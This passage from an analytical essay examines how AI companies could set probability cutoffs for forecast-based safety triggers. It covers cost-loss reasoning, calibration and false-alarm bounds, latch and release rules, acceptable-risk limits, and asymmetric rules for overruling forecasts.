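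Suppose a crossing in the example run could come only on day 180, when the last stage of training ends. Deciding takes 14 days and building takes 90, so the day-60 forecast is the last one that leaves enough time to act. On day 30 the forecast is 12%, which is above the cutoff. But the forecasters expect to know much more by day 60. They think there is a 20% chance that the forecast will then be 40%, and an 80% chance that it will be 5%.

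- If the company builds on day 30, its expected cost is $20 million plus 12% of $200 million, or $44 million.
- If it never builds, it expects to lose 12% of $400 million, or $48 million.
- If it waits and builds only when the day-60 forecast is 40%, its expected cost is 0.2 × $100 million + 0.8 × $20 million, or $36 million.

Waiting saves $8 million, even though the forecast has already passed the cutoff. On day 60, no later forecast can arrive in time, so the simple formula applies and the company builds if the forecast is 40% but not if it is 5%.

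On day 30, the 134-day horizon reaches only day 164, so waiting is the rule for a crossing on day 180, and no calculation is needed. If a crossing does fall within the horizon, waiting another month will make the safeguards late.

Late safeguards still have some value, so the real deadline is less strict than the one in the formula. In this example, waiting would be worthwhile even if a late build prevented only 30% of the loss instead of 50%, but not at 25%. A fixed date in the protocol is still better, because a company allowed to wait whenever waiting seems worthwhile can always argue that next month's forecast will be better.

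Waiting also has no value unless the next forecast could change the decision. If the company expected a forecast of either 11% or 13% on day 60, it would build in both cases and gain nothing by waiting. Hurricane forecasts reliably improve as a storm gets closer, but forecasts of AI capabilities may not improve with time, especially for abilities that barely show up in earlier models.

Shortening the lead time is another way to benefit from later forecasts. *What Is Six Hours Worth?* (Regnier, 2020) found that each six-hour cut in lead time can reduce the false alarm rate by more than 10% for decision makers in some regions who need 48 to 72 hours' notice of a storm. An AI company can make a similar gain by buying equipment in advance. If that shortened the build from 90 days to 60, the horizon would fall from 134 days to 104, and the company could wait for one more forecast before committing.

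### Forecasters who are usually too low

The formula assumes that the forecasts are calibrated. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) describes acting on a forecast without regard to its reliability as taking it "at face value". A company whose past forecasts have tended to be too low would be mistaken to treat new ones this way.

Suppose crossings followed 15% of the time when the forecasters said 5%. In odds, 5% is 1 to 19 and 15% is 3 to 17, so the true odds were about 3.35 times the stated ones. If the error in log-odds is the same at every level, the company can find the stated forecast that corresponds to a true 10%:

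$$\ln\frac{0.10}{0.90} - \left(\ln\frac{0.15}{0.85} - \ln\frac{0.05}{0.95}\right) = -2.20 - 1.21 = -3.41.$$

Log-odds of −3.41 are a probability of 3.2%. To act at a true 10%, the company has to set its stated cutoff near 3.2%.

The correction requires a longer record than most companies will have. If the 15% came from 3 crossings in 20 forecasts, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from 3% to 38%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who said 5% twenty times would see three or more crossings about 8% of the time. Forecasts of harmless events can lengthen the record, but they provide only indirect evidence.

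The company should also make the correction only once, to either the forecasts or the cutoff, and the protocol has to specify which. Some weather forecasters deliberately overstate small chances of rain so that people will take an umbrella. If an AI company's forecasters likewise overstated the risk because they thought the cutoff was too high, and the company then lowered the cutoff, the trigger would go off much too early.

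### Several thresholds at once

A company usually watches more than one capability threshold. Suppose it watches ten, each with just under a 10% chance of being crossed, and the crossings are independent. With a 10% cutoff, no trigger fires, even though the chance of at least one crossing is about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

That is acceptable if each threshold needs its own $20 million safeguard, because each of the ten decisions is still right when considered separately. But if one safeguard covers them all, as better protection of the model's weights might, it is a serious mistake, because the company pays once to reduce the danger from any of the ten crossings. If the loss is $400 million no matter how many thresholds are crossed, the company should act when the chance of at least one crossing reaches 10%, which happens when each threshold has about a 1% chance of being crossed.

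Real thresholds are unlikely to be independent, because general progress tends to raise a model's scores in many areas together. If a model always crossed all ten thresholds together, the chance of at least one crossing would be just 10%. The actual chance is between 10% and 65%. Combining ten separate forecasts as if they were independent would overstate it, so the company should forecast "at least one crossing" directly for any safeguard that several thresholds share.

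### The middle or the top of the range

Forecasters often give a range around their central estimate. If they put the chance of a crossing at 6%, with a plausible range of 1% to 20%, a 10% cutoff is met when it applies to the upper end of the range but not when it applies to the central estimate.

The cost-loss model uses the mean probability. Expected loss rises linearly with probability, so a company that is sure the chance is 6% has the same expected loss as one that thinks 1% and 11% are equally likely. Using the upper end of the range is more cautious, and it gives companies a reason to reduce their uncertainty. But it also gives them a reason to claim more certainty than they have, and overconfidence is already more common than underconfidence.

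A cutoff on the upper end of the range for the test score, however, is no more cautious than an ordinary probability cutoff, provided that the company uses the right percentile. In the weather example in *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value*, a user whose cost-loss ratio is 0.1 should act when the 90th percentile of forecast rainfall is above zero, which is the same rule as acting on a 10% chance of rain. In the example run, the central forecast is a test score of 27%, but with an error term of 0.80 the 90th percentile is just under 51%. This is above the 50% threshold because the chance of crossing the threshold is above 10%.

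Some triggers use the lower end of the confidence interval. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes an observed trigger based on AISI's 32-step simulated attack. It fires when the lower confidence bound on a model's rate of complete attacks is above zero, so that the result doesn't depend on "a single noisy draw". But under the paper's statistical method, one success in ten attempts gives a lower bound of about 0.25%, so a single success is still enough. A rule based on the upper bound would be far stricter, since a model would have to fail 36 times in a row to bring that bound below 10%.

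### Working back from an acceptable risk

Regulators in other industries often start with a harm and decide how much risk of it to accept. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing must not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the UK's nuclear regulator considers a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million "broadly acceptable".

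*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) applies this approach to AI. A company might state, for example, that its system must not add more than a set number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. The company then works out which capabilities would push the risk past that limit. Koessler and colleagues want these limits to inform decisions, not determine them, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable.

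A forecast trigger needs one further step. Let R be the highest acceptable probability of the disaster and q the probability that an unprotected crossing leads to it. The cutoff is then

$$c = \frac{R}{q}.$$

The US Food and Drug Administration makes a similar calculation for medical devices. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it combines the likelihood that a device malfunctions, the likelihood that the malfunction harms a patient and the number of patients exposed.

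In the example run, q is 20%, because one unprotected crossing in five leads to the $2 billion disaster. If the company accepts a 1% chance of that disaster within the horizon, the cutoff for building safeguards is 1%/20%, or 5%. The safeguards halve q to 10%, so they keep the risk within the 1% limit only until the forecast reaches 10%. Above that, the company has to do more, such as pausing.

| Rule | Build safeguards at | Pause at |
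|---|---:|---:|
| Cost-loss | 10% | 50%, or 63% once the build has started |
| At most a 1% chance of disaster within 134 days | 5% | 10% |
| At most a 1% chance of disaster per year | 1.8% | 3.7% |

The two approaches differ most on the pause. Under the cost-loss model, a company with a forecast of 11% should build safeguards and continue training. Under either version of the limit, it should already have started building safeguards and must now stop training. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) takes the stricter view that development must wait until the company can reach the level of protection its risk limit requires.

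R/q does not depend on the cost of acting. This is an advantage when the company has reason to exaggerate that cost, but it can also delay a build that is already worth its cost. If the build cost only $2 million, it would be worth paying for at any forecast above 1%, but the limit would not require it until the forecast reached 5%. Safety regulators usually address this with two limits, as the UK's nuclear regulator does. Risks above the upper limit are unacceptable however much it would cost to reduce them. Between the two limits, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which takes cost into account. A company could do the same with forecast triggers by starting the build at whichever cutoff is lower, 5% in the example, and using the acceptable-risk limit for the pause.

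A limit can also treat one huge disaster differently from many small ones. Suppose an unprotected crossing had a 2% chance of causing a $20 billion disaster instead of a 20% chance of causing a $2 billion one. The average loss would still be $400 million, so the cost-loss cutoff would stay at 10%. A regulator would probably set a much lower R for the larger disaster, though there is little agreement on how low. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the limits Koessler and colleagues found in other industries range from one in a million to one in a hundred billion.

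Several thresholds can share one limit. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* compares the total acceptable risk to a budget that a developer divides among capabilities. If ten thresholds shared a 1% budget equally, each would get 0.1%, and its cutoff for the build would be 0.5%. Without a shared budget, a company could accept the full 1% risk for each of the ten thresholds. Koessler and colleagues cite a precedent from rocket launches, where a single limit replaced three separate ones.

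The method's weak point is q. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) conclude that the field has no agreed best method for estimating the harm an AI system will cause. Most current models assume that their inputs are independent, which is rarely justified. Dropping the assumption is hard, because a model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten inputs has 45. One proposal, from a team that includes some of the same researchers, uses networks of conditional probabilities to set thresholds that could trigger a pause or a mandatory audit. But someone still has to estimate those probabilities from little historical data.

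AI companies have mostly not tried to choose a probability cutoff. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives them low scores for setting a risk tolerance and recommends that they state their maximum acceptable risk as a probability and a severity.

### When the loss is unknown

The most obvious objection to a calculated cutoff is that nobody knows L, even roughly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls cost-benefit analysis "poorly suited" to safety decisions under high uncertainty, partly because it works badly for harms that are hard to quantify. If L in the example run could be anything from $40 million to $4 billion, the cutoff could be anything from 100% to 1%.

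This is a good reason to distrust a precise cutoff, but not to wait for better estimates. Suppose the company considers losses of $40 million, $400 million and $4 billion equally likely. The average loss is $1.48 billion, which gives a cutoff of 2.7%. Averaging the three cutoffs instead would give 37%, which is wrong because the largest loss contributes most of the expected harm. Uncertainty this large about L therefore lowers the cutoff well below the 10% that the middle estimate gives.

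A company that doesn't want to assign probabilities to the three losses can compare the largest regret from each choice, meaning how much worse it could turn out than the other. At a forecast of 11%, building wastes at most about $18 million, which happens if the loss is really $40 million. Not building costs up to $200 million more than building, which happens if the loss is really $4 billion. The two regrets are equal at a forecast of about 2%, close to the figure from averaging. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* mentions a related approach, "Robust Decision Making", in which planners test each option against many possible futures. Climate and disaster planners use it widely, but its value for frontier AI is largely untested.

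Some conclusions hold even when the estimates behind them are very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview could add about $68 billion a year, before allowing for AI's help to defenders. Many of their inputs are their own assumptions, and the added cost scales with the $500 billion estimate. At the bottom of the interval, the added cost would still be about $14 billion, far above the $1 billion they use for comparison, which comes from a California law on catastrophic AI risk. Their conclusion about access limited to vetted customers is much less certain because it depends on how well the vetting works. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to set a threshold.

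Averaging fails when the worst case is extreme. If L were $10 trillion, the cutoff for the $20 million build would be 0.0004%, and even the pause would have a cutoff of 0.002%. The company would have to take every action before every training run, whatever the forecast. A company that takes such losses seriously would do better to build the safeguards unconditionally and argue openly about whether to train the model.

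### Who pays and who decides

The developer pays most of the cost of acting early, but a disaster would mainly harm other people. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore choose too high a cutoff, even if it reasons perfectly. If the company in the example run expected to bear a quarter of the $400 million loss, its cutoff would be 40%. If it expected to bear 5%, its cutoff would be 200%, and it would never act because no probability can exceed 100%.

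CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* finds that in nuclear energy, aviation, food and medicines, government agencies rather than companies commonly define how much risk is acceptable. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that neither engineers nor self-certifying companies can decide acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI, and calls for structured public deliberation to set them. Standards bodies would then turn the agreed rates into technical requirements.

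Regulators have no agreed public figure to adopt yet. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which reports a survey of 166 experts and a public consultation, starts from the premise that it remains unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them. The Frontier Model Forum points out that aviation regulators could rely on accident data and well-understood failures, which AI lacks. According to *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, developers already set a risk tolerance implicitly through the safeguards they choose. Stating that tolerance openly would at least let other people object to it.

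A regulator could set only L or R, the parts that concern harm to others, and leave the company to estimate C, because the company knows what its engineers and computers cost. The company would have a reason to exaggerate C, since doubling it to $40 million would raise the cutoff to 20%, and the 11% forecast on day 60 would no longer trigger the commitment. But an auditor can check a construction budget much more easily than an estimate of how much damage a cyberattack would do.

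A regulator also has to consider harms that a company might ignore. If a pause delays a useful medical tool, it also harms patients, so a fair C for a pause may be higher than the company's own figure. The difference is probably small for the build.

Making cutoffs public would also help with competition. A company with a 5% cutoff pays for safeguards more often than rivals with a 20% cutoff. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose common minimum standards for cutoffs, with each company free to be stricter. They concede that no existing body could enforce these standards across companies.

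### False alarms and misses

A low cutoff produces many false alarms. If the forecasts are calibrated and every alarm comes at exactly 10%, nine alarms in ten will be false, and there is a 59% chance that the first five will all be false. After five false alarms, engineers may resent the interruptions, and executives may want to raise the cutoff. Revising the forecast every month also gives it several chances to reach the cutoff in each run.

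The model can include this cost. Sneh Gulati and Buck Sampson, whose study of hurricane forecasts PreventionWeb describes, extended the usual calculation to cover injuries, evacuation costs and the long-term cost of losing public trust. For the example run, let T be the damage to trust from a false alarm. The company should then act when

$$p > \frac{C+T}{eL+T}.$$

If T is $20 million, the cutoff rises from 10% to 18%. But a missed crossing also damages trust. If a miss costs $200 million in lost trust and early action avoids that cost, the denominator grows by $200 million and the cutoff falls to 9.5%. Concern about trust therefore does not always justify raising the cutoff.

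Misses can make a forecast trigger worse than having no forecast. *Predictability and economic value* shows that a forecast's value depends on how many events it catches, how often it gives a false alarm, how common the event is and the user's cost-loss ratio. Suppose that crossings occur in 20% of a company's training runs, safeguards cost $20 million per run, and each missed crossing causes $200 million in avoidable losses. A trigger that catches 80% of crossings and goes off in 30% of the other runs costs an average of $16 million per run, half for safeguards and half for losses from missed crossings. If it catches only 65% of crossings, the average rises to $21.4 million, and the company would do better to ignore the forecast and build safeguards for every run.

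In this example, a miss is as bad as ten unnecessary builds, so a company should be careful about raising the cutoff to reduce false alarms, because that also increases misses. A better forecasting method or a shorter build can reduce both.

Graded actions make false alarms easier to tolerate, because people will accept fruitless $2 million reviews for much longer than they will accept halted training runs. The company can also state in advance how many false alarms it expects. If it announces that about nine in ten alarms at its cutoff will be false, five false alarms in a row would be unremarkable, but fifty would be strong evidence that the forecasts are too high, since calibrated 10% forecasts would produce fifty in a row only about once in 200 times.

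## When the forecast changes during training

Suppose the company in the example run puts the chance of a crossing by the end of training at 4% on day 0, 7% on day 30, 12% on day 60 and 6% on day 90. With a 10% cutoff, the trigger fires on day 60. It doesn't fire on day 0 or day 30 because its 134-day horizon ended before training did on those days, so the chance of a crossing within the horizon was no higher than 4% and 7%. On day 90 the same method gives a figure below the cutoff, and the engineers who have just started on the safeguards want to know whether to stop.

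The commitment has to answer these questions in advance. It also has to specify which changes to the forecast count, because a company can lower its estimate from 12% to 6% by testing a new checkpoint or by changing its training plan or forecasting method.

### New data, new plans and new methods

The forecast usually changes because of new data. On each scheduled day, the company runs the registered code on the latest scores, and the result replaces the old forecast. The new forecast doesn't need approval, and nobody can ask for another one a week later because they dislike it.

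A changed training plan is different, because the old forecast was about a run that will no longer happen. Suppose the company decides on day 70 to double the run's computing power. The test scores are the same, but if each doubling adds 0.4 to the model's log-odds, the chance of a crossing estimated from the six-model curve rises from 11% to about 24%, partly because the longer extrapolation has a larger error term. The company should use the same protocol to make the new forecast and file it before starting the extra training.

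The commitment needs a minimum size for such changes, so that engineers don't have to file a new forecast for every small adjustment. It could require one for any new training method, or for any increase of more than 10% in computing power. The company has to measure the increase from the original plan, since otherwise it could nearly double the run in eight steps of 9% without filing a new forecast. Cuts to the plan can fairly lower the forecast too, because a smaller run is less dangerous, but the lower figure holds only as long as the company keeps to the smaller plan.

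A new training plan can also break the forecasting method. Howe found this in small networks that suddenly learn to classify images after a long delay. A forecaster that combined several internal signals gave a median warning of 10,400 training steps, about 60% of the delay, with few false alarms. When Howe altered the training so that one of those signals no longer tracked progress, the forecaster gave little or no warning. The change had disrupted the signals that kept false alarms down. A simpler probe still gave warning, but it gave more false alarms on runs that merely looked promising. After changing its training method, the company should therefore repeat the protocol's checks on its own assumptions and use the backup method if they fail.

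The commitment should prohibit changing the protocol for the current run, for the reasons given earlier. The company can still publish the forecast the new method would have produced, and use that method for the next run.

People will disagree about whether something counts as new data or a change to the protocol. Suppose another company publishes test results for a new family of models on day 80. The results are new data if the registered rule for including models already covers that family, but the protocol has changed if someone has to edit the rule to include them. A workable test is whether the registered code would accept the new item without edits.

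### How often a calibrated forecast reaches the cutoff

Monthly revisions to the forecast give each training run several chances to set off the trigger, but good forecasts limit how often this can happen.

Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, study forecasters who keep revising their forecast of a single event. They call such a sequence calibrated if each forecast is the right probability given all the forecasts up to then. This makes the sequence a martingale, which means that the expected next forecast equals the present one:

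$$E[p_{i+1} \mid p_1,\dots,p_i] = p_i.$$

The 7% forecast on day 30 can become 12% or 3% on day 60, but the possible values, weighted by their probabilities, have to average 7%. If the company could expect the forecast to rise, it should have given a higher number on day 30.

Now let the company stop reading forecasts as soon as one reaches the cutoff c. Since every revision averages zero, the forecast at which it stops still averages the starting value p. The runs that reached the cutoff each contribute at least c to this average, and the others can't contribute less than zero. So

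$$c \times P(\text{the trigger fires}) \le p, \quad\text{or}\quad P(\text{the trigger fires}) \le \frac{p}{c}.$$

This is a case of an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939, and *p-value peeking and estimating extrema* (2020) proves the general form in the same way. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) explains it with a gambling example, in which the chance of ever doubling your money in a sequence of fair bets is at most one half. A forecast that starts at 4% must multiply by 2.5 to reach 10%, so its chance of ever reaching 10% is at most 1/2.5, or 40%.

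Out of 100 runs that start with a forecast of 4%, at most 40 set off the trigger. If all 40 do so at a forecast of exactly 10%, 4 have a real crossing and 36 are false alarms. A 10% cutoff breaks even at that rate of false alarms.

Pipping-Gamón and Wyner (2026), in *The Blown Lead Paradox*, worked out the exact share of false alarms among runs where nothing happens. Their subject is sport, where commentators like to quote the highest win probability reached by a team that went on to lose. For a forecast that moves smoothly, without jumps,

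$$P(\text{peak} \ge c \mid \text{no crossing}) = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-c}{c} = \frac{0.04}{0.96}\cdot\frac{0.90}{0.10} = 37.5\%.$$

That is 36 of the 96 runs without a crossing. Even a perfect forecaster would raise an alarm in more than a third of the harmless runs, so an executive who cites these alarms as proof that the method is broken is making the same mistake as a fan who thinks a team with a 90% chance of winning should never lose. In about one in nine evenly matched games, the eventual loser should have had a 90% chance of winning at some point.

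Monthly forecasts can jump past the 10% cutoff, which lowers the number of alarms. If the average alarm comes at 12%, as in the example run, at most 33 runs in 100 set off an alarm, 4 with real crossings and 29 false. But if one of the four crossings arrives with no warning and all alarms come at exactly 10%, there are only 30 alarms, 27 of them false. A low count of false alarms can therefore mean that the forecasts are missing crossings.

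### Why a moving window behaves differently

The bound applies only when every forecast is about the same event. Foster and Stine stress in *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* (2021) that the event must stay fixed while the forecaster's information grows. A trigger defined over "the next 134 days" covers a different period each day, so its successive forecasts are about different events.

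The timeline estimate used earlier shows the difference. It gave a 10% chance of a crossing by day 60, 25% by day 120 and 45% by day 180. The first case is a fixed event, a crossing by day 180, and its forecast starts at 45%. By day 60, one run in ten has crossed and its forecast is 100%, while the other nine are at 39%, so the average is still 45%.

The forecast for "the next 120 days" starts at 25%, and in every run that has not crossed by day 60 it has risen to 39%. It rises only because the window now covers a more dangerous part of training. If the forecast were for a fixed event, it could reach a 30% cutoff in at most 83 runs in 100 (25/30), but here it does so in at least 90.

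These alarms are justified because the danger is closer, and a moving window is the right basis for deciding when to start building. But it is a poor basis for judging the forecaster, because nobody can tell from the number alone whether news or the date raised it. Overlapping windows also don't suit the usual tests for series of separate forecasts, which assume that the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast. It would be simplest for the company to file two figures each time, one for the moving window, which controls the trigger, and one for a crossing by day 180, which outsiders can use to check the method.

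### What the revisions reveal about a forecaster

Outsiders can learn from the second figure before any forecast crosses the cutoff. If the forecasts rise between day 0 and day 60 in nearly every run, the company's initial forecasts are too low. Outsiders can also check whether the forecasts move too much.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, measure movement by adding up the squares of the revisions, and uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, the two have to balance. Over a sequence that ends when the outcome is known,

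$$E\left[\sum_i (p_{i+1}-p_i)^2\right] = p_0(1-p_0).$$

The chance of getting two heads from two coin tosses starts at 25%. It rises to 50% if the first toss is heads, then goes to 100% or 0% after the second. Movement is the sum of the squared changes, so the path 25%, 50%, 0% has a movement of 0.0625 + 0.25, or 0.3125. The average over all four possible results is 0.1875, which is 0.25 × 0.75. Someone whose forecasts regularly move more than this is changing their mind without learning enough to justify it.

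Many people change their forecasts too much. Augenblick and Rabin examined 593,218 forecasts that 3,408 volunteers made about 291 geopolitical events, and found 20% more movement than the reduction in uncertainty could explain. Among the people who forecast most often, this excess movement was a lasting trait, with a correlation of 0.71 between one half of the year and the other. Its causes include overreacting to news and forgetting what one already knew. Too little movement is usually a sign of the opposite faults, such as underreacting or clinging to a first impression.

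A forecaster can fail this test and still look well calibrated. Augenblick and Rabin give the extreme case of someone who considers only the latest piece of evidence. When this person says 30%, the event happens 30% of the time, but the forecasts never stop swinging back and forth. A company could easily build such a forecaster by fitting its curve to the newest checkpoint alone. Wilkinson and Ferro's definition rules this out, because it requires each forecast to use at least the information behind the earlier ones. The protocol should therefore require the day-90 forecast to use the scores from days 0, 30 and 60.

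Earlier researchers looked at individual updates to ESPN's win probabilities for NBA basketball games and found them broadly calibrated. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner checked 8,276 whole games and found too many collapses, with 6.3% of games falling into a range that should contain at most 5%. Teams also lost more often than the forecasts implied after their published chance of winning first reached 95%. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner found no such fault in ESPN's forecasts for 1,848 American football games.

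That last check fits a forecast trigger well. It compares the average forecast that set off the trigger with the share of those runs that crossed. However, a company would need far more runs than it has. If ten runs set off the trigger at 12% each, 1.2 of them should cross on average, but there is a 28% chance that none will.

The movement test is just as demanding at low probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin advise against using it until the total movement in the data is at least 3. A run that starts at 4% has an expected movement of only 0.0384, so the company would need about 78 runs. It could reach the minimum with a dozen forecasts of harmless abilities that have about an even chance of appearing, since each has an expected movement of 0.25. Detecting a mild bias takes many more forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin simulated a forecaster who gave new evidence 20% too much weight. The test detected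 this bias only about 10% of the time with 10 sequences, and 62% of the time with 100.

Foster and Stine offer a filter for forecasts that move too much. It reduces the excess movement and lowers the average squared error without rebuilding the original model. A company could fit such a filter on earlier runs and register it as part of its method.

### Four rules for a forecast that falls again

The forecast was 12% on day 60 and is 6% on day 90. In this example, the company approved the spending in advance, so work began on day 60. (With the 14-day decision period described earlier, every date below would be two weeks later.) The company could follow any of four rules.

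| Rule | What happens | Safeguards ready | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the latest forecast | The build starts on day 60 and stops on day 90 | Not unless the forecast rises again | Part-built safeguards when the danger returns |
| Latch | The build starts on day 60 and continues | Day 150 | One mistaken forecast binds the company for the whole run |
| Latch, with release after two successive forecasts under 5% | The build starts on day 60; the earliest possible release is day 150 | Day 150 | Release before a late crossing |
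| Average the last two forecasts | The averages are 5.5%, 9.5% and 9%, so the trigger never fires | Never | A real rise sets off the trigger a month late |

Following the latest forecast seems the most rational rule, since a calibrated forecast already reflects everything the company knows. By day 90 the company has spent about $6.7 million and needs another $13.3 million to finish. If finished safeguards would still save $200 million in a crossing, finishing is worthwhile at any forecast above 6.7%. At 6% the company should therefore stop, although it expects to save only $1.3 million.

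Stopping and restarting would easily cost more than that. If the forecast is back at 11% on day 120, the engineers have 60 days of work left and finish on day 180 instead of day 150. A single low forecast would also end the company's obligation, which gives its staff a strong reason to want one.

A latch avoids this by committing the company to finish the build once the trigger fires. The case for finishing gets stronger every month because the remaining cost falls. By day 120, that cost is $6.7 million, and finishing is worthwhile at any forecast above 3.3%.

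A latch is risky because it preserves errors. Suppose the right figure is 7% throughout the run, and each forecast has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.3 in log-odds. Any single forecast then has about a 10% chance of reaching the cutoff, and the chance that at least one of six monthly forecasts does is 46%. This is tolerable when the latch triggers a $20 million build, but less so when it pauses training, because one bad forecast could stop the run for good.

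A release rule reduces repeated alarms by setting a lower level for switching the alarm off than for switching it on, as a thermostat does. If a company ended the alarm at a forecast of 5%, the chance of the forecast reaching 10% again would be up to one half, so the company could often face a second alarm. Waiting until the forecast fell to 1% would reduce that maximum chance to one in ten.

Release can also come too early, with the company standing down before a crossing. Imagine 100 runs that fire at 12%, with forecasts that move in small steps, and a company that releases as soon as the forecast touches 5%. On average, 12 of these runs will cross. In about 93 of the 100, the forecast falls to 5% before any crossing, and 5% of those runs still cross later. So between four and five of the 12 crossings, more than a third, happen after the company has stood down. Waiting for two low forecasts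 should help somewhat, but keeping finished safeguards ready to switch back on protects better.

In the example run, the release rule doesn't reduce the cost of building the safeguards. The 6% forecast on day 90 is not low enough to count, so the two required low forecasts can come on days 120 and 150 at the earliest, and the safeguards are complete by day 150. The rule can still save the cost of running them afterwards, which may be large if monitoring takes as much computing power as it did for Astra.

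Averaging the last two forecasts is the weakest of the four. It smooths out noise but gives month-old information the same weight as new information. If the day-90 forecast had been 15% instead of 6%, the average would have reached 13.5% and triggered on day 90, with the safeguards ready on day 180. A filter fitted to past forecasts removes noise better.

The best combination is probably a plain latch for the build and a release rule for anything that imposes a continuing burden, including limits on training.

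### Jumps, late training and later tools

None of these rules helps if the forecast never rises. Even a forecast that is a martingale can jump suddenly. Forecasters could say 4% every month in 100 runs, four of which cross without warning, and be perfectly calibrated even though the trigger never fired.

This is a practical worry because some abilities appear suddenly, which defeats extrapolation, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Looking inside the model can sometimes help. The internal warning sign that Howe used in very small models also appeared before the ability to copy from earlier text in OLMo-2, a family of public models. The sign was present at the checkpoint after 1 billion tokens of training, when the ability was still missing. The ability had appeared by the checkpoint at 21 billion. Nobody has shown that a comparable signal exists for an ability like breaking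 into company networks.

The order of training causes a more predictable kind of jump. Reinforcement learning usually comes late and can greatly raise scores on practical tasks. If the example run spends its first 120 days on pretraining, the day-90 checkpoint has had no reinforcement learning. A low score on that checkpoint may mean that the model is weak, or only that developers have not yet trained it to apply what it learned in pretraining. In the second case, the fall from 12% to 6% would be much less reassuring than it looks, which is another reason to latch.

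A company can reduce the problem by giving every checkpoint the same short fine-tuning before testing it, and by scheduling an extra forecast in the protocol just before reinforcement learning begins. When a Google team completes a post-training run, the stage that includes reinforcement learning, Google checks whether the model's abilities have materially changed. That is a sensible time to look for a threshold crossing, but it is too late to start work on safeguards that take 90 days.

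Better tools can also raise the score after day 180, so the moving-window forecast continues as long as the company keeps the weights. For the same reason, a trigger that has fired should stay in effect after training ends. The company can lift it under the release rule or by deleting the model.

### A backstop and a limit on training

The observed trigger has to stay in force because forecasts can miss crossings entirely. It works without a theory of how abilities develop. In the Astra case, OpenAI placed new restrictions on the model almost immediately after a few days of test results, and it did not need to have expected those results.

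But a backstop acts only after the model crosses the threshold. Suppose the model in the example run crosses it on day 120. The safeguards won't be ready until day 150, even though the forecast trigger fired on day 60, which was as early as anyone could reasonably ask. The observed trigger stops work on the model, but the weights already exist, so the company has to guard them for 30 days with security it has already judged inadequate.

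The company can avoid this only by not training such a model until the safeguards are ready. This need not be a full pause, because the company could hold back only the stage most likely to bring a jump and let the rest continue. OpenAI set a precedent in August 2026 when it held back its largest reinforcement learning run, though a forecast was not the reason. During the hold, it used smaller-scale training to study model behaviour and test its safeguards. After the large run restarted, it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

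In the example run, the company would postpone reinforcement learning from day 120 to day 150. Suppose half of the 12% chance of a crossing falls in that month, and the delay moves those crossings to a time when the safeguards work. The delay then saves 6% of $200 million, or $12 million, so it is worthwhile if it costs less than that. A full pause, at $100 million, is not. Once the forecast has dropped to 6%, the delay saves only about $6 million, so latching this limit is harder to justify than latching the build. A company that accepts at most a 1% chance of disaster doesn't have this choice, because its rule required it to stop at 10%.

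The company can add a ceiling on the score. Until the safeguards are ready, it stops training at the first checkpoint whose score could cross the threshold before the next test. If tests are monthly and scores multiply by 1.6 every 30 days, the ceiling is 31%, as calculated earlier for Google's kind of alarm. Weekly tests would raise the ceiling to about 44%, letting the company train for longer. The ceiling does not help if the score jumps from 20% to 50% between two tests, so it should supplement the delay to reinforcement learning, not replace it.

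### Who may overrule the number

Sooner or later someone at the company will believe that the registered forecast is wrong. The commitment should treat the two directions differently.

Anyone responsible for safety should be able to act as if the forecast were higher. The head of security may have heard about a new training technique, or the human panel may be uneasy about something the curve can't reflect. They can start the build without anyone's approval and without waiting for the forecast to rise. If they are wrong, the company has spent up to $20 million early. They should record the decision, and the company should still score the original forecast, so that cautious overrides don't make the method look better or worse than it was.

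The company should have to give written reasons and get approval from a named outside evaluator before it acts as if the forecast were lower. Work on the safeguards continues in the meantime. If the evaluator has 14 days to answer, the wait costs about $3 million. If the evaluator doesn't answer in that time, the trigger stays in effect.

Some requests will deserve approval. On day 65 the company might find that eight of the 100 sealed tasks had leaked into the training data and pushed up the day-60 score. An evaluator can check this by scoring the other 92. A research director's feeling that progress is about to slow would not justify approval, because the protocol was meant to replace such feelings.

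OpenAI already assigns the burden of proof this way, on a much shorter timescale, in its new monitoring system. When the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

### The case for more discretion

The best argument against binding a company this tightly is that its forecasting method may be bad. Google says its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" because the science is still developing, and it lets staff reset an alert threshold after a model has reached it. A fixed rule based on immature science can require expensive work that brings no benefit. Companies' good judgement has also sometimes worked better than their written rules. OpenAI announced stronger safeguards in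 June 2025 as its models approached the High level for biology, although no probability cutoff obliged it to, and Anthropic's pause on new releases in November 2026 went beyond what its policy required.

In all of those examples, however, companies chose to be more careful, which the asymmetric rule allows. The rule restricts only their freedom to be less careful than the forecast requires, which is where a company's interests are most likely to affect its judgement.

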